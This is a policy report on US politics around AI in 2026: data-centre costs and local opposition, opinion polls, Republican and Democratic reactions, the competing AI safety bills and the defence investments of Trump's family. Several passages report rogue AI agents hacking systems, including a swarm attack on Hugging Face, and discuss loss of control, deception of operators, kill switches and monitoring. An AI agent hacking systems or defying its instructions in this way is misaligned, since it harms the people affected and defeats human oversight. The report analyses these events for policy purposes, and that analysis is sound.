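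A data center can raise other customers' electricity bills if the utility builds power lines and plants for it and recovers part of the cost from everyone, or if the extra demand pushes up wholesale prices. In PJM, a grid region that covers all or part of 13 states, power plants received about $29 per megawatt per day in 2024–25 for promising to be available, and about $270 the next year. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of that next year's $14.7 billion cost to data centers. But a large customer that pays its full share can lower other customers' bills by spreading the utility's fixed costs over more sales. The effect on bills depends heavily on the contract between the utility and the data center.

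In a poll reported by E&E News' *What do people know about data centers*, only 39% of likely supporters of a local data center still backed it when presented with a hypothetical cost increase of $25 a month, while 48% turned against it.

Some data centers evaporate a lot of water to keep their computers cool, and their fans and backup generators can be loud. Tax breaks make data centers look like a worse deal. Michigan, for example, exempts large data centers from sales and use taxes if they invest at least $250 million, but requires them to create only 30 jobs.

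### The dispute in Saline Township

Saline Township is a farming community near Ann Arbor, Michigan, where the developer Related Digital wanted to build a data center for OpenAI and Oracle. In September 2025 the township board voted 4–1 against rezoning about 575 acres of farmland for it. Related Digital and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was illegally excluding a legitimate use of land. The board settled within weeks and let the project go ahead. In return, the developer promised about $14 million for fire departments, farmland preservation and community projects.

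Residents kept protesting. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, published a photograph of their rally on December 1, 2025, and put the project's cost at $7 billion. That month Michigan's utility regulator approved the power contracts without the full hearing the state's attorney general wanted. Construction was under way by the time Fox 10 Phoenix released *Not in my backyard*, which gave the cost as $16 billion and reported that many residents worried about losing farmland.

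In Saline, the opponents were elected local officials and their neighbors, and they lost, but opponents have done better elsewhere. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, estimated that $64 billion worth of American projects were blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months. These figures are more than a year old, and they overstate the loss because a delayed project may still go ahead and a developer can take a blocked one to another town.

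Companies were still building many data centers. ConstructConnect's *Gallup Survey Finds Local Opposition to Data Centers as U.S. Construction Surges* (2026) reported $46.5 billion in construction starts through March 2026 and another $63.2 billion in late-stage plans for the rest of the year. It also listed permits, grid access, water and scrutiny of tax incentives among the hurdles developers faced in places such as Seattle and Ohio. Trump was right that permits can be an obstacle, but he blamed "Destructive Forces" for what are often ordinary disputes about land and money.

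### Polls before September 14

Gallup (2026) telephoned 1,000 adults between March 2 and 18 and asked whether they favored or opposed "a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". Of all respondents, 71% were opposed and 48% were strongly opposed. The margin of error was four points. Only 53% opposed a nuclear plant in their area. Opponents of data centers cited water and energy use, pollution and rising utility costs, while supporters cited jobs and tax revenue, according to The Decoder's *Americans would rather live next to a nuclear plant* (2026).

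People who oppose data centers may not know much about them. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reported in June that few respondents said they knew a lot about data centers.

The most useful poll for testing Trump's claim is Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adult citizens between June 16 and July 19. Opposition to local data centers was 61%, up from 49% in a survey that ended in March. Gallup's March figure was much higher than 49%, so the exact level evidently depends on the method and wording. Annenberg also found that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, unchanged since the spring. If one campaign were turning people against both AI and data centers, both numbers would probably have risen.

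NBC News released a poll of more than 7,000 adults on September 6, eight days before Trump's posts. Seventy percent were more worried than excited about AI, and 81% said the government was not doing enough to regulate it, according to KYMA's *NBC News poll reveals Americans' feelings toward AI and data centers* (2026). Forty-five percent strongly opposed data centers in their own area, while 9% strongly favored them.

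### Polls after the posts

*Trump and AI* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16. Only 19% approved of Trump's handling of AI policy and 52% disapproved, although 37% approved of his performance as president. Among Republicans, 40% approved of his AI policy and an unusually high 42% were unsure. Asked to choose between safety and innovation in AI, 76% of voters prioritized safety and 12% innovation, but the choice was crude because most people presumably want both.

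Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, comes closer to testing the hoax claim. Seventy-three percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and only 11% were not concerned at all. Ninety-one percent thought it was important for the country to establish guardrails, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

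This is close to what Amodei wanted, but in the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Trump's posts don't seem to have changed many minds, since 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. In October, an AP-NORC poll found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

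Opinions about AI can be widespread without deciding many votes. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026), a September 17 report from the progressive polling group Navigator Research, found that only 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority, even after that share had more than doubled since December.

The October poll in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) shows most clearly why Trump was wrong to combine opponents of data centers with people who fear human extinction from AI. About two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centers in the country, but only 33% saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction. Even if that entire 33% opposed data centers, about half of the opponents would not share the fear that Trump called a hoax.

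The parties also divide differently on the two subjects. An Economist/YouGov poll of September 18–21 found a wide partisan gap on how serious the risks are (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

| Poll | View | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March | Oppose a local AI data center | 75% | 74% | 63% |
| *Trump and AI*, September | Put safety before innovation | 80% | 77% | 73% |
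| YouGov, September | AI risks are very serious | 53% | 45% | 29% |
| ABC News, October | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 34% | 24% |

Republicans were much less likely than Democrats to consider the risks of AI very serious, but most still didn't want a data center nearby. Many could therefore agree with Trump about the risks of AI but disagree with him about building data centers near their homes.

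### Why Google is building in Finland

Trump blamed American permits for Google's plans in Finland. Google (2026) gave other reasons when it announced on September 9 that it would invest at least €13 billion (about $15 billion) there in 2027 and 2028. It plans new data centers in Muhos, Kajaani and Vaala and an expansion in Hamina, where it bought a former paper mill in 2009. The northern sites are near carbon-free power and existing power lines with spare capacity. Google also signed a 22-year agreement to buy electricity from the Loviisa nuclear plant, which produces about 10% of Finland's electricity. According to Google, the plant could not have run beyond 2030 without the agreement.

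Google said the new data centers would support its services for European people and businesses. *Google deepens its commitment to Finland with a €13 billion investment* (Koley, 2026) also cites growing demand for Search, Maps and Gemini. Neither announcement mentions American permits. A data center in Ohio would serve European customers less well than one in Finland, because distance slows responses and some customers want their data kept in Europe. *Meet the data center capital of Europe* (Hong, 2026) reports that TikTok is investing €1 billion in a Finnish data center for the second reason.

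Google has asked for faster American permits for power plants and transmission lines, so Trump didn't invent the complaint. An executive may also have raised it with him in private. But Google has kept building in the United States. In November 2025 it announced a $40 billion investment in Texas through 2027, more than two and a half times the size of the Finnish plan.

Finland then turned out to be a bad example of easy permitting. On October 6, the Finnish Licensing and Supervision Authority told Google's subsidiary to suspend environmentally significant work at Muhos and Kajaani until the legally required environmental assessments were complete. Contractors had been clearing trees since March. The order also covered topsoil removal, road construction and drainage changes, but allowed planning and soil surveys to continue. Google had earlier said it was acting under forestry law, but the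 authorities replied that separate legislation governs the assessments, according to Xinhua's *Finnish authority halts work at Google data center sites over environmental assessment* (2026).

Google said on October 14 that it would resume work only after the environmental impact assessments (Rahko, 2026, *Google ilmoittaa jatkavansa töitä Muhoksella ja Kajaanissa vasta ympäristövaikutusten arvioinnin valmistuttua*). By then workers had felled an estimated 250,000 trees at Muhos. The company's country manager apologized (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google Finland cleared about 250,000 trees for a planned data centre*).

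Many Finns had also begun to raise concerns like those of Saline's residents. More than 96,000 people signed a citizens' initiative for tighter control of data centers, according to *Google told to halt work on Finnish data centers* (Hong, 2026). Adjusted for population, that would be almost six million signatures in the United States. The signatories wanted lawmakers to protect the price and supply of electricity and to charge data centers a fee for the damage they do.

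### Jobs and investment

Trump called AI and data centers the greatest engine of economic development in history. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up only about 4% of the economy. He cautioned that without the AI boom, other investment might have partly taken its place.

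The local benefits are more modest, and most come early. Google estimates that its Finnish investment will support more than 37,000 jobs during construction, about 16,000 of them in the construction industry, and add an average of €3.6 billion a year to Finland's economy. Once the data centers are running, it expects them to support 7,000 jobs. That is nearly €1.9 million of investment per lasting job, even counting jobs at suppliers and in local shops and restaurants. The job and economic figures are Google's own projections, and the company had an incentive to make them attractive.

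A town can still benefit overall if the data center pays substantial property taxes. Whether AI will outdo oil or the internet depends on how people use it, which construction figures don't measure.

### Evidence of a coordinated campaign

Opposition to data centers is openly organized. Data Center Watch had found 142 activist groups in 24 states by March 2025. That December, more than 230 environmental and community groups, led by Food & Water Watch, sent Congress a letter asking for a national moratorium on new data centers. They published the letter to draw attention, whereas a conspiracy would require hidden direction or illegal conduct.

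AI safety groups are organized too, and much of their money comes from a few donors. The most important is Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics can reasonably ask how much influence such a funder has, but it publishes its grants.

The evidence of foreign involvement is thin. Senator Tom Cotton's request for an investigation does not show that any occurred, and the Chinese-speaking ChatGPT users in OpenAI's report had no known effect on public opinion.

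A foreign campaign would also have to be extremely effective to explain the polls. Issues & Insights tracked 36 demographic groups, and at least 70% of each were concerned about data centers. Rising bills and construction on nearby farmland are much simpler explanations.

Investigators could still find that a foreign government had secretly paid an American group to campaign against data centers. The group might then have broken the law on foreign agents, and prosecutors would have good reason to charge it, but local residents' complaints about electricity prices would still need to be addressed.

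## Republicans, Democrats and the bills before Congress

Polls showed that large majorities in both parties supported guardrails on AI, and many Republicans in Congress did not want to call the danger a hoax. By the day Trump posted, lawmakers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, as Bullis reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). None of the safety bills had enough support to pass.

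### Republicans who left room for a law

John Thune, the Senate majority leader, disagreed with Trump more openly than other Republican leaders did. On September 14, his first day back from a five-week break, he told reporters that "Congress has a job to do" and that AI carried "potential consequential risks". About frontier models he said, "Guardrails there make sense to me." *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reports that he also wanted a light touch and complained that some people always describe the worst case. Thune had worked on AI legislation for years and was writing a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator from Minnesota, to make frontier developers guard against catastrophic risks and accept federal oversight.

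House Speaker Mike Johnson took several positions in three days. On Sunday, September 13, he posted that "we all have a sense of urgency to create guardrails" (Boudreaux, *Trump bashes AI regulations as rift in Congress widens*, 2026). On Monday he said that "we may need to do something", but that some guardrails already existed and companies had to take responsibility. On Tuesday he said that AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", and that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

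These statements are consistent if Johnson meant guardrails that companies set for themselves. But Amodei's plan did not include a moratorium, so Johnson was partly arguing against a proposal the executives had not made.

Johnson also said that Congress "is not the expert on this subject", and he admitted on a podcast that he had never used an AI chatbot. Congress's lack of expertise is a good reason to leave technical decisions to an expert agency, as it does with aircraft and drugs. But it does little to justify trusting the companies, because lawmakers who can't judge the technology also can't tell how well the companies are policing themselves.

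More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina said, "It's not a hoax," and Representative Ralph Norman of South Carolina agreed. Representative Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey said lawmakers should not be "cavalier". Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana worried about "the Terminator risk", that AI could become something like an independent species and stop working for people. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota objected on political grounds, calling Trump's stance "the least popular position in America".

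The dozen or so Republicans who took the risk seriously are a small share of the roughly 270 in Congress, but members of Trump's party rarely contradict him on the record. Their position committed them to very little, though. Tillis wanted the industry to begin with "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate itself. Congress could then put some of the results into law.

Johnson defended Trump by saying the president was only telling people that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". That is a fair reading of the "Hoax Buster" posts, but in the afternoon post Trump also included "all other things bad" in the hoax.

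### Republicans who suspected a money grab

Other Republicans shared the suspicion behind Vance's "Trojan horse" remark. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said the warnings looked like "rent-seeking by giant companies", according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026). Rent-seeking means using political influence to get income a company could not earn by competing.

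Senator Rick Scott, a former governor of Florida, said that companies asked him for regulation all the time when he was governor because they wanted less competition. He also thought that people with families should not build something that would kill their families. Amodei wanted a rule for all AI companies because one company's exit would not stop its competitors, so Scott's second point is reasonable only for a company that could stop the danger by quitting.

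Some Republicans who distrusted the companies were still concerned about the risk. Ted Budd of North Carolina asked whether the companies were creating demand for security products they planned to sell later. He opposed a slowdown because China was not slowing down, but he also wanted companies to focus their engineering on safety. Cruz was working on the Thune–Klobuchar bill while complaining about rent-seeking.

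Republicans on the House Science Committee supported the other half of Trump's claim by publicizing, on the day of his posts, their investigation into "potential foreign influence" behind organized opposition to data centers. Brian Babin of Texas and Rich McCormick of Georgia, who lead the committee's Republicans on the subject, reposted the message.

### Josh Hawley's populist campaign

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, distrusts AI companies at least as much as Cruz does, but he thinks the government should regulate them. He had already attacked social media companies over alleged censorship of conservatives, fought the traffic-camera company Flock over surveillance and warned about chatbots that endanger children, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026).

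On September 30 Hawley held a hearing on AI agents that break into computer systems. He called the agents "a product" and said the makers of a recklessly made product should be responsible if it crashes an emergency room or shuts down a bank. The day before, he had announced a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. He said it would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to users who set an agent to commit crimes (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

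That would partly fill the gap in computer crime law that the Hugging Face attack exposed. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that hacking laws can be hard to use because prosecutors must prove intent, a standard that legislators wrote for human criminals. He wanted Congress to go further than Hawley and adopt strict liability for developers.

Suppose an agent shuts down a hospital's computers while trying to finish an unrelated task. Under a recklessness standard, the hospital would usually have to show that the developer knew of a serious risk and ignored it. Under strict liability, it would only have to show that the agent caused the damage. A company can also benefit under a recklessness standard from not looking closely at its own model, unless someone else tests the model and tells the company what is wrong.

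Hawley's campaign is closest to the administration's views on liability, since Vance also wanted to rely on product liability. But Hawley's Republican colleagues at the hearing mostly sided with Trump. Scott repeatedly said that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears but did not want the United States to fall behind China. Ashley Moody of Florida was more interested in rules, and asked about transparency and incident reporting.

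Democrats praised Hawley's comments. His relations with them had suffered after the January 6, 2021 Capitol riot because he voted against certifying the 2020 election. Politico said he could help write AI legislation in 2027 whichever party won the midterms.

### What Democrats wanted

Representative James Walkinshaw of Virginia answered Trump's post the same day. "Trump calls warnings about AI a 'SICK conspiracy,'" he wrote on X, adding that researchers were warning that the risks were real. He wanted Johnson to cancel the coming House recess because "Congress cannot take a six-week break from this". Some other House Democrats also asked to delay it until Congress passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

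The party's leaders made similar demands. Hakeem Jeffries, the House minority leader, called for "decisive congressional action immediately" and wanted to slow AI development. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, said voluntary pledges did not "meet this moment" and told Congress to act that week.

Democrats agreed that voluntary commitments were not enough but disagreed about what should replace them. Jeffries pointed to the work of Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat whose bill with the California Republican Jay Obernolte would temporarily override state laws on AI development. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted strong federal standards and independent testing, and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

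Trahan said her bill should "just be the start". She spoke on September 15 at the Pro-Human AI Assembly in Washington, where the other speakers included former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont who votes with the Democrats. Sanders had called in December 2025 for a national moratorium on new data centers, a much blunter measure than anything in Trahan's bill.

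Democrats needed to settle on one proposal, but in October they released two more. Cantwell published her own framework for dealing with catastrophic risks. On the same day, a House Democrat released a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### AI in the midterm campaign

Before the warnings from Coxon and his colleagues, AI had come up in Senate races mostly in arguments about data centers and electricity. Republicans wanted to show voters that data centers would not raise their utility bills. In the week of Trump's posts, the House passed a bill on data centers' electricity costs that did not address the dangers researchers had described.

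Sargent (2026), in *Trump’s Angry Tirades on AI Accidentally Wreck GOP’s Midterm Strategy*, argued that the posts made it much harder for Republicans to look concerned about AI. The article appeared in The New Republic, a left-leaning magazine, but Cramer, a Republican, had said much the same. Early polls on Trump's handling of AI support their view. Republican strategist Jason Roe thought politicians who took up the issue could win support outside their own parties.

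Johnson suspected that the timing was political. "We've all seen this movie before," he said, describing a catastrophe being created 49 days before an election. Democrats used the warnings, but the warnings came from researchers and executives, including Musk, one of the largest donors to Trump's 2024 campaign.

Democrats went on to win majorities in both chambers. AI was not a major reason for the win, since it was rarely the headline issue in the campaign, according to Smith (2026) in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. Few voters had named AI as a policy priority in September.

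### What the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would do

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced their own bill in the Senate almost a year before the posts. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would require developers of advanced AI to join a testing program run by the Department of Energy.

The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would impose duties on anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use, beginning when a developer takes steps to start training. Unlike the state laws in California and New York, the bill has no exemption for companies with low revenue. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but only Congress could put it into effect.

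A covered developer would have to join the program and, on request, give the department the system's code, training data, weights and details of how it was trained. The developer could not release the system, sell it or give outsiders access to it without complying. Publishing the weights for anyone to download would count as a release.

The department would have 90 days to set up the program. Its testers would measure how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident", which includes loss of control, weaponization by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and deceiving the people who run the model. They would try to get past the model's safeguards with methods at least as good as those of real attackers. The developer would then get a formal report on the risks and the safety measures.

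Within 360 days, the secretary would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on standards, certification and licensing. The bill calls for options "including potential nationalization" if AI far beyond human ability seems likely to arise, a highly unusual provision for a Republican to propose, even as an option to study. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

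A developer that refused to take part, or released a model without complying, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. That is 73% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, but only 0.73% for one that brings in $50 billion. The bill sets no maximum, so a court could fine a large company more. It also doesn't specify which officials would pursue the fine. The Justice Department would probably have to take the company to court.

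The bill requires a developer to participate in the Energy Department's testing and hand over what the department asks for, but nothing in the text stops the developer from releasing a model that did badly. If a company planned to release an unsafe hacking model, department officials could know about the danger before the release, which would be a real improvement. But if the company had cooperated, they would still have to persuade it to wait or find another law to stop it. A strict energy secretary might argue that a company has not participated until the tests are finished, though the bill does not define participation that way.

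The duties apply before release, so the bill could cover models like the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. A company might argue that the bill doesn't cover a model it never plans to sell, because the model is not for commercial use. If the bill did apply, the department could have requested that model and tested it before the attack. But developers only have to provide information on request, so OpenAI would not have had to report the attack unless asked. California's allegation that OpenAI kept most of its incidents from the public suggests that a reporting duty would be useful.

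Testers would also need to decide what counts as losing control. The bill's definition includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. That covers both the Hugging Face attack and a chatbot that uses a word its developer told it to avoid, so Congress would learn very little from a count that mixed the two.

The Energy Department is well suited to run the program because it has national laboratories with powerful computers and staff with decades of experience handling nuclear secrets. But the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests frontier models, and a second program would compete with it for scarce experts. A government collection of every frontier model's weights would also be a very attractive target for spies. The bill also provides no money for the program.

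Hawley said he was glad the administration was already doing some of this informally, and he wanted to "firm it up" so that the testing would continue. This directly answers Trump's claim that a strong president is the only guardrail AI needs, because the testing would no longer depend on who was president.

### After the request for a vote

On September 15, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote. In a letter obtained by Axios, the senators wrote that the recent attacks by swarms of agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage they could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

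Johnson had already signaled that the House would not act on AI before its recess. House members left Washington that week and did not plan to return until after the election. The Senate had sent the Hawley–Blumenthal bill to the Commerce Committee in 2025. The committee's chairman, Cruz, was working on a rival bill with Klobuchar and Thune, who controlled the Senate's schedule.

Two weeks later, at Hawley's hearing, Blumenthal was still urging colleagues to support it. By then, Hawley was also promoting his new liability bill.

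Some senators tried to pass bills faster by unanimous consent, which requires no recorded vote if no senator objects. Kennedy planned to try this on September 16 with a bill that would require AI companies to have a "kill switch" for their models. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that he thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably afterwards too.

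Warner tried to pass an AI safety bill by unanimous consent, but a Republican blocked it by objecting. By October, AI safety no longer had the unopposed support that this procedure requires. The Senate did pass two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, as Belmore reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026).

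### The rival bills

Thune and Klobuchar had not published their bill by mid-September. It built on one the Commerce Committee had approved in the previous Congress. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft by Senate negotiators that is probably the same bill. The draft would give AI companies a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm), let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

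| Bill | What developers would have to do | What the federal government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Take part in testing and hand over code, data and weights on request | Test models and fine developers that refuse, while leaving state laws alone |
| Draft by Senate negotiators | Meet a duty of care | Block unsafe models and override state AI laws |
| Obernolte–Trahan (Frontier Act) | Publish a safety framework covering catastrophic risks | Oversee safety through the Commerce Department and override state laws on AI development for three years |
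| Lieu–Moran | Build in a kill switch | Order a shutdown through the Department of Homeland Security |
| Kennedy | Have a kill switch that the company controls | Leave control of the switch to the company |

The Senate draft is the toughest of these bills on unsafe releases, which is surprising because Thune and Cruz were helping to write it. If it became law, officials would no longer have to stretch export controls to stop a release. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would give officials much more information about a model but less power over it than the Senate draft would.

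Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote the stronger of the two kill-switch bills. A kill switch is easy to explain to voters, but it would not have helped much in July, because OpenAI's agents ran on computers the company controlled and it could have stopped them if it had noticed what they were doing. A developer also cannot switch off a model whose weights people have already downloaded. A kill switch is useful when someone is watching the model closely enough to know when to use it, so it needs monitoring rules to go with it.

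At Hawley's hearing, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research recommended such rules. He wanted Congress to require embedded evaluations during model development and internal use, and to make companies preserve agents' chains of thought so investigators can follow what the agents did. Neither kill-switch bill would be a substitute for these rules.

### Preemption

Republicans had been trying to override state AI laws since well before Trump's posts. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many of these laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it, with only Tillis voting to keep it. Republican leaders then considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, but gave up in early December. Trump signed his order against state AI laws a week or so later.

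Obernolte and Trahan sought a compromise in a June 2026 draft that would write some existing federal programs into law and preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). By September, supporters were describing the preemption as applying to laws on AI development. Preemption of that kind would affect California's act on frontier models much more than a state law about how landlords or employers use AI.

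A time limit makes preemption easier to accept, because states would regain their powers if Congress did not renew it. But AI can change a lot in three years, and states could not respond to a new danger in frontier development during that period. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group complained the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

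The companies' complaint about differing state rules is strongest for AI development. A developer can't easily train one model to California's standards and another to New York's, so the strictest large state may set the rules for everyone. Its legislators would then have power over people who can't vote for them. The states' defenders can reply that Congress has had years to write a national standard and hasn't.

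Whether preempting state laws is worthwhile depends largely on how strong the federal rules are. California already requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. If a federal law required the same and barred states from going further, Californians would gain little, although people in states without such a law would gain something. If the federal law added testing and the power to block a dangerous model, it would provide protection that no state offers. Cantwell's position is compatible with preemption under this stronger law, but not under one that only matches California's.

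### Why Congress did not act

Preemption was hard to settle because neither party could pass a law alone. Thune's 53 Republicans needed at least seven other senators to reach 60 votes. Cruz and Klobuchar's talks had stalled by late September. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Cruz said any committee vote would now have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress, and that the delay frustrated him.

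Trump could also veto whatever passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. The threat probably mattered before any bill reached him, because party leaders don't like to spend time on a bill that divides their members and then fails. It also gave Republicans less reason to defy him, since voting for a bill he then vetoed would anger him without producing a law.

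In their bills, Hawley and Blumenthal gave the work to the Energy Department, Obernolte and Trahan to the Commerce Department, and Lieu and Moran to the Department of Homeland Security. Each choice brings in different committees, whose members guard their authority. Trahan argued that AI safety should be "out in the open where the public can see it", not hidden among the national security agencies. The Trump administration had kept its testing classified.

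The division of AI work among committees also had some odd results. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the negotiations over its main AI bill in mid-September. Hawley had to hold his hearing on rogue agents in a subcommittee responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. Lieu privately suggested that Democrats create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House. This would reduce the problem, though select committees often can't send bills to the floor.

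AI companies lobbied heavily, but not all for the same policies. OpenAI said it wanted a law that "materially raises the safety bar" and that its staff had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in the weeks before Hawley's hearing. Altman declined to testify, though OpenAI said it had received the invitation only five days beforehand.

The companies and their investors also spent money on elections. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that favors light regulation, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Money on this scale can make lawmakers cautious even if nobody spends it against them, but its effect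 is hard to separate from what they already believed, because Republicans had opposed a lot of business regulation long before AI companies had lobbyists.

The simplest obstacle was a lack of time. Thune returned from his five-week break on September 14, several days after the first warnings, and House members left Washington later that week. Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch on September 15, several attendees said. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, doubted that any proposal would get a vote in the time available.

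Congress usually moves fast in a crisis only when leaders in both parties want to. Obernolte, the lead Republican on the Frontier Act, did not think a few more weeks in Washington would get it passed. He was probably right, because the bill had been public since June and its supporters had not settled the disputes over preemption during the summer.

### After the November elections

The new Congress takes office on January 3, 2027, with Democrats in control of the House and the Senate. Bills that have not passed by then expire, and their sponsors, including Hawley and Blumenthal, would have to reintroduce them.

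Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election. Smith connects the fall to the change in Congress, but it is hard to say how much of the loss reflected fear of regulation. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties with Europe.

Oversight is the easiest of these, because it doesn't need Trump's signature. From January, Democratic committee chairs can call hearings and subpoena documents from companies and officials. They could ask what the administration's secret testing framework covers and why it restricted Anthropic's models in June. Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee, so a bill that only overrode state laws would have trouble getting through the committee.

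Passing a law is still difficult. Democrats need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and many more to override a veto. In December 2020, Trump vetoed the annual defense bill, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits, and Congress overrode him within ten days. Lawmakers could attach AI rules to a future defense bill, but Republicans supported the 2020 bill mainly for the military funding and pay it authorized, and they might insist on removing the AI rules first.

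In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026), who works at the libertarian Cato Institute think tank, sees the veto as an advantage. He thinks Democrats' desire for heavy regulation and Trump's preference for light regulation could together produce a modest law that addresses the main concerns.

Democrats have a decent alternative to a weak bill, which is to pass nothing. California's and New York's laws would then stay in force, and other states could add their own. Trump can't override those laws by executive order, so he needs Congress for the preemption he has wanted since 2025. In return, Democrats can ask for mandatory testing or the power to block unsafe models. Trump would then have to decide whether overriding the states is worth signing the kind of rules he rejected in September.

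## AI-linked defense business of Trump's family and allies

Some of Trump's critics suspect that his policies on AI and defense serve his family's investments. Funds linked to his sons Donald Trump Jr. and Eric Trump have bought into at least 15 companies that do business with the military, and several officials who dealt with AI have held AI investments. Contract records and securities filings leave little doubt about the investments. It is much harder to connect them to Trump's rejection of AI rules, partly because few of the sons' companies make the kind of AI the rules were about.

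### What the sons own

Trump Jr. became a partner in the venture capital firm 1789 Capital in November 2024, days after his father won the election. He is not on its investment committee but shares in its profits, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lawmakers call for Pentagon probe of Trump family-backed companies* (2026), which carries the Washington Post's reporting. Eric Trump makes his defense investments through American Ventures, the venture arm of Dominari Holdings, an investment bank in Trump Tower.

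In July 2026 the Post counted $3.2 billion in federal contracts, investments and loans to the 15 companies after the two funds became involved, plus $3.1 billion in options for future work. Of the $3.2 billion, SpaceX received $2.1 billion and Anduril $1 billion, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to DoD IG re Corruption in Pentagon Awards Process* (2026), so the other 13 companies shared about $100 million. But those 13 held 58% of the options, or about $1.8 billion, according to percentages Webull took from the Post's investigation.

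The table shows six of the companies. Information on most of the awards comes from the senators' letter and ABC News' *Trump sons' investments have won billions in Pentagon contracts since his election* (2026), which put the total at more than $6 billion by October, including promised money.

| Company | Family link | Product | Role of AI | Main awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril | 1789 Capital invested in June 2025 | Drones, submarines and other weapons | Central | About $1.8 billion in contracts since the investment, and $2.9 billion from the Navy toward a Maryland plant |
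| Hadrian Automation | 1789 Capital invested in 2025 and 2026 | Precision parts | Runs the factories | $900 million from the Navy and up to $80 million from the Army, March 2026 |
| Foundation Future Industries | American Ventures invested, and Eric Trump is an adviser | Humanoid robots | Central | $24 million in research contracts, April 2026 |
| Powerus | Both sons invested through American Ventures | Drones | Partial | Up to $90 million from the Air Force, July 2026 |
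| Unusual Machines | Trump Jr. owns shares and is on the advisory board | Drone motors and parts | None in the motors | Army order for 3,500 motors, October 2025 |
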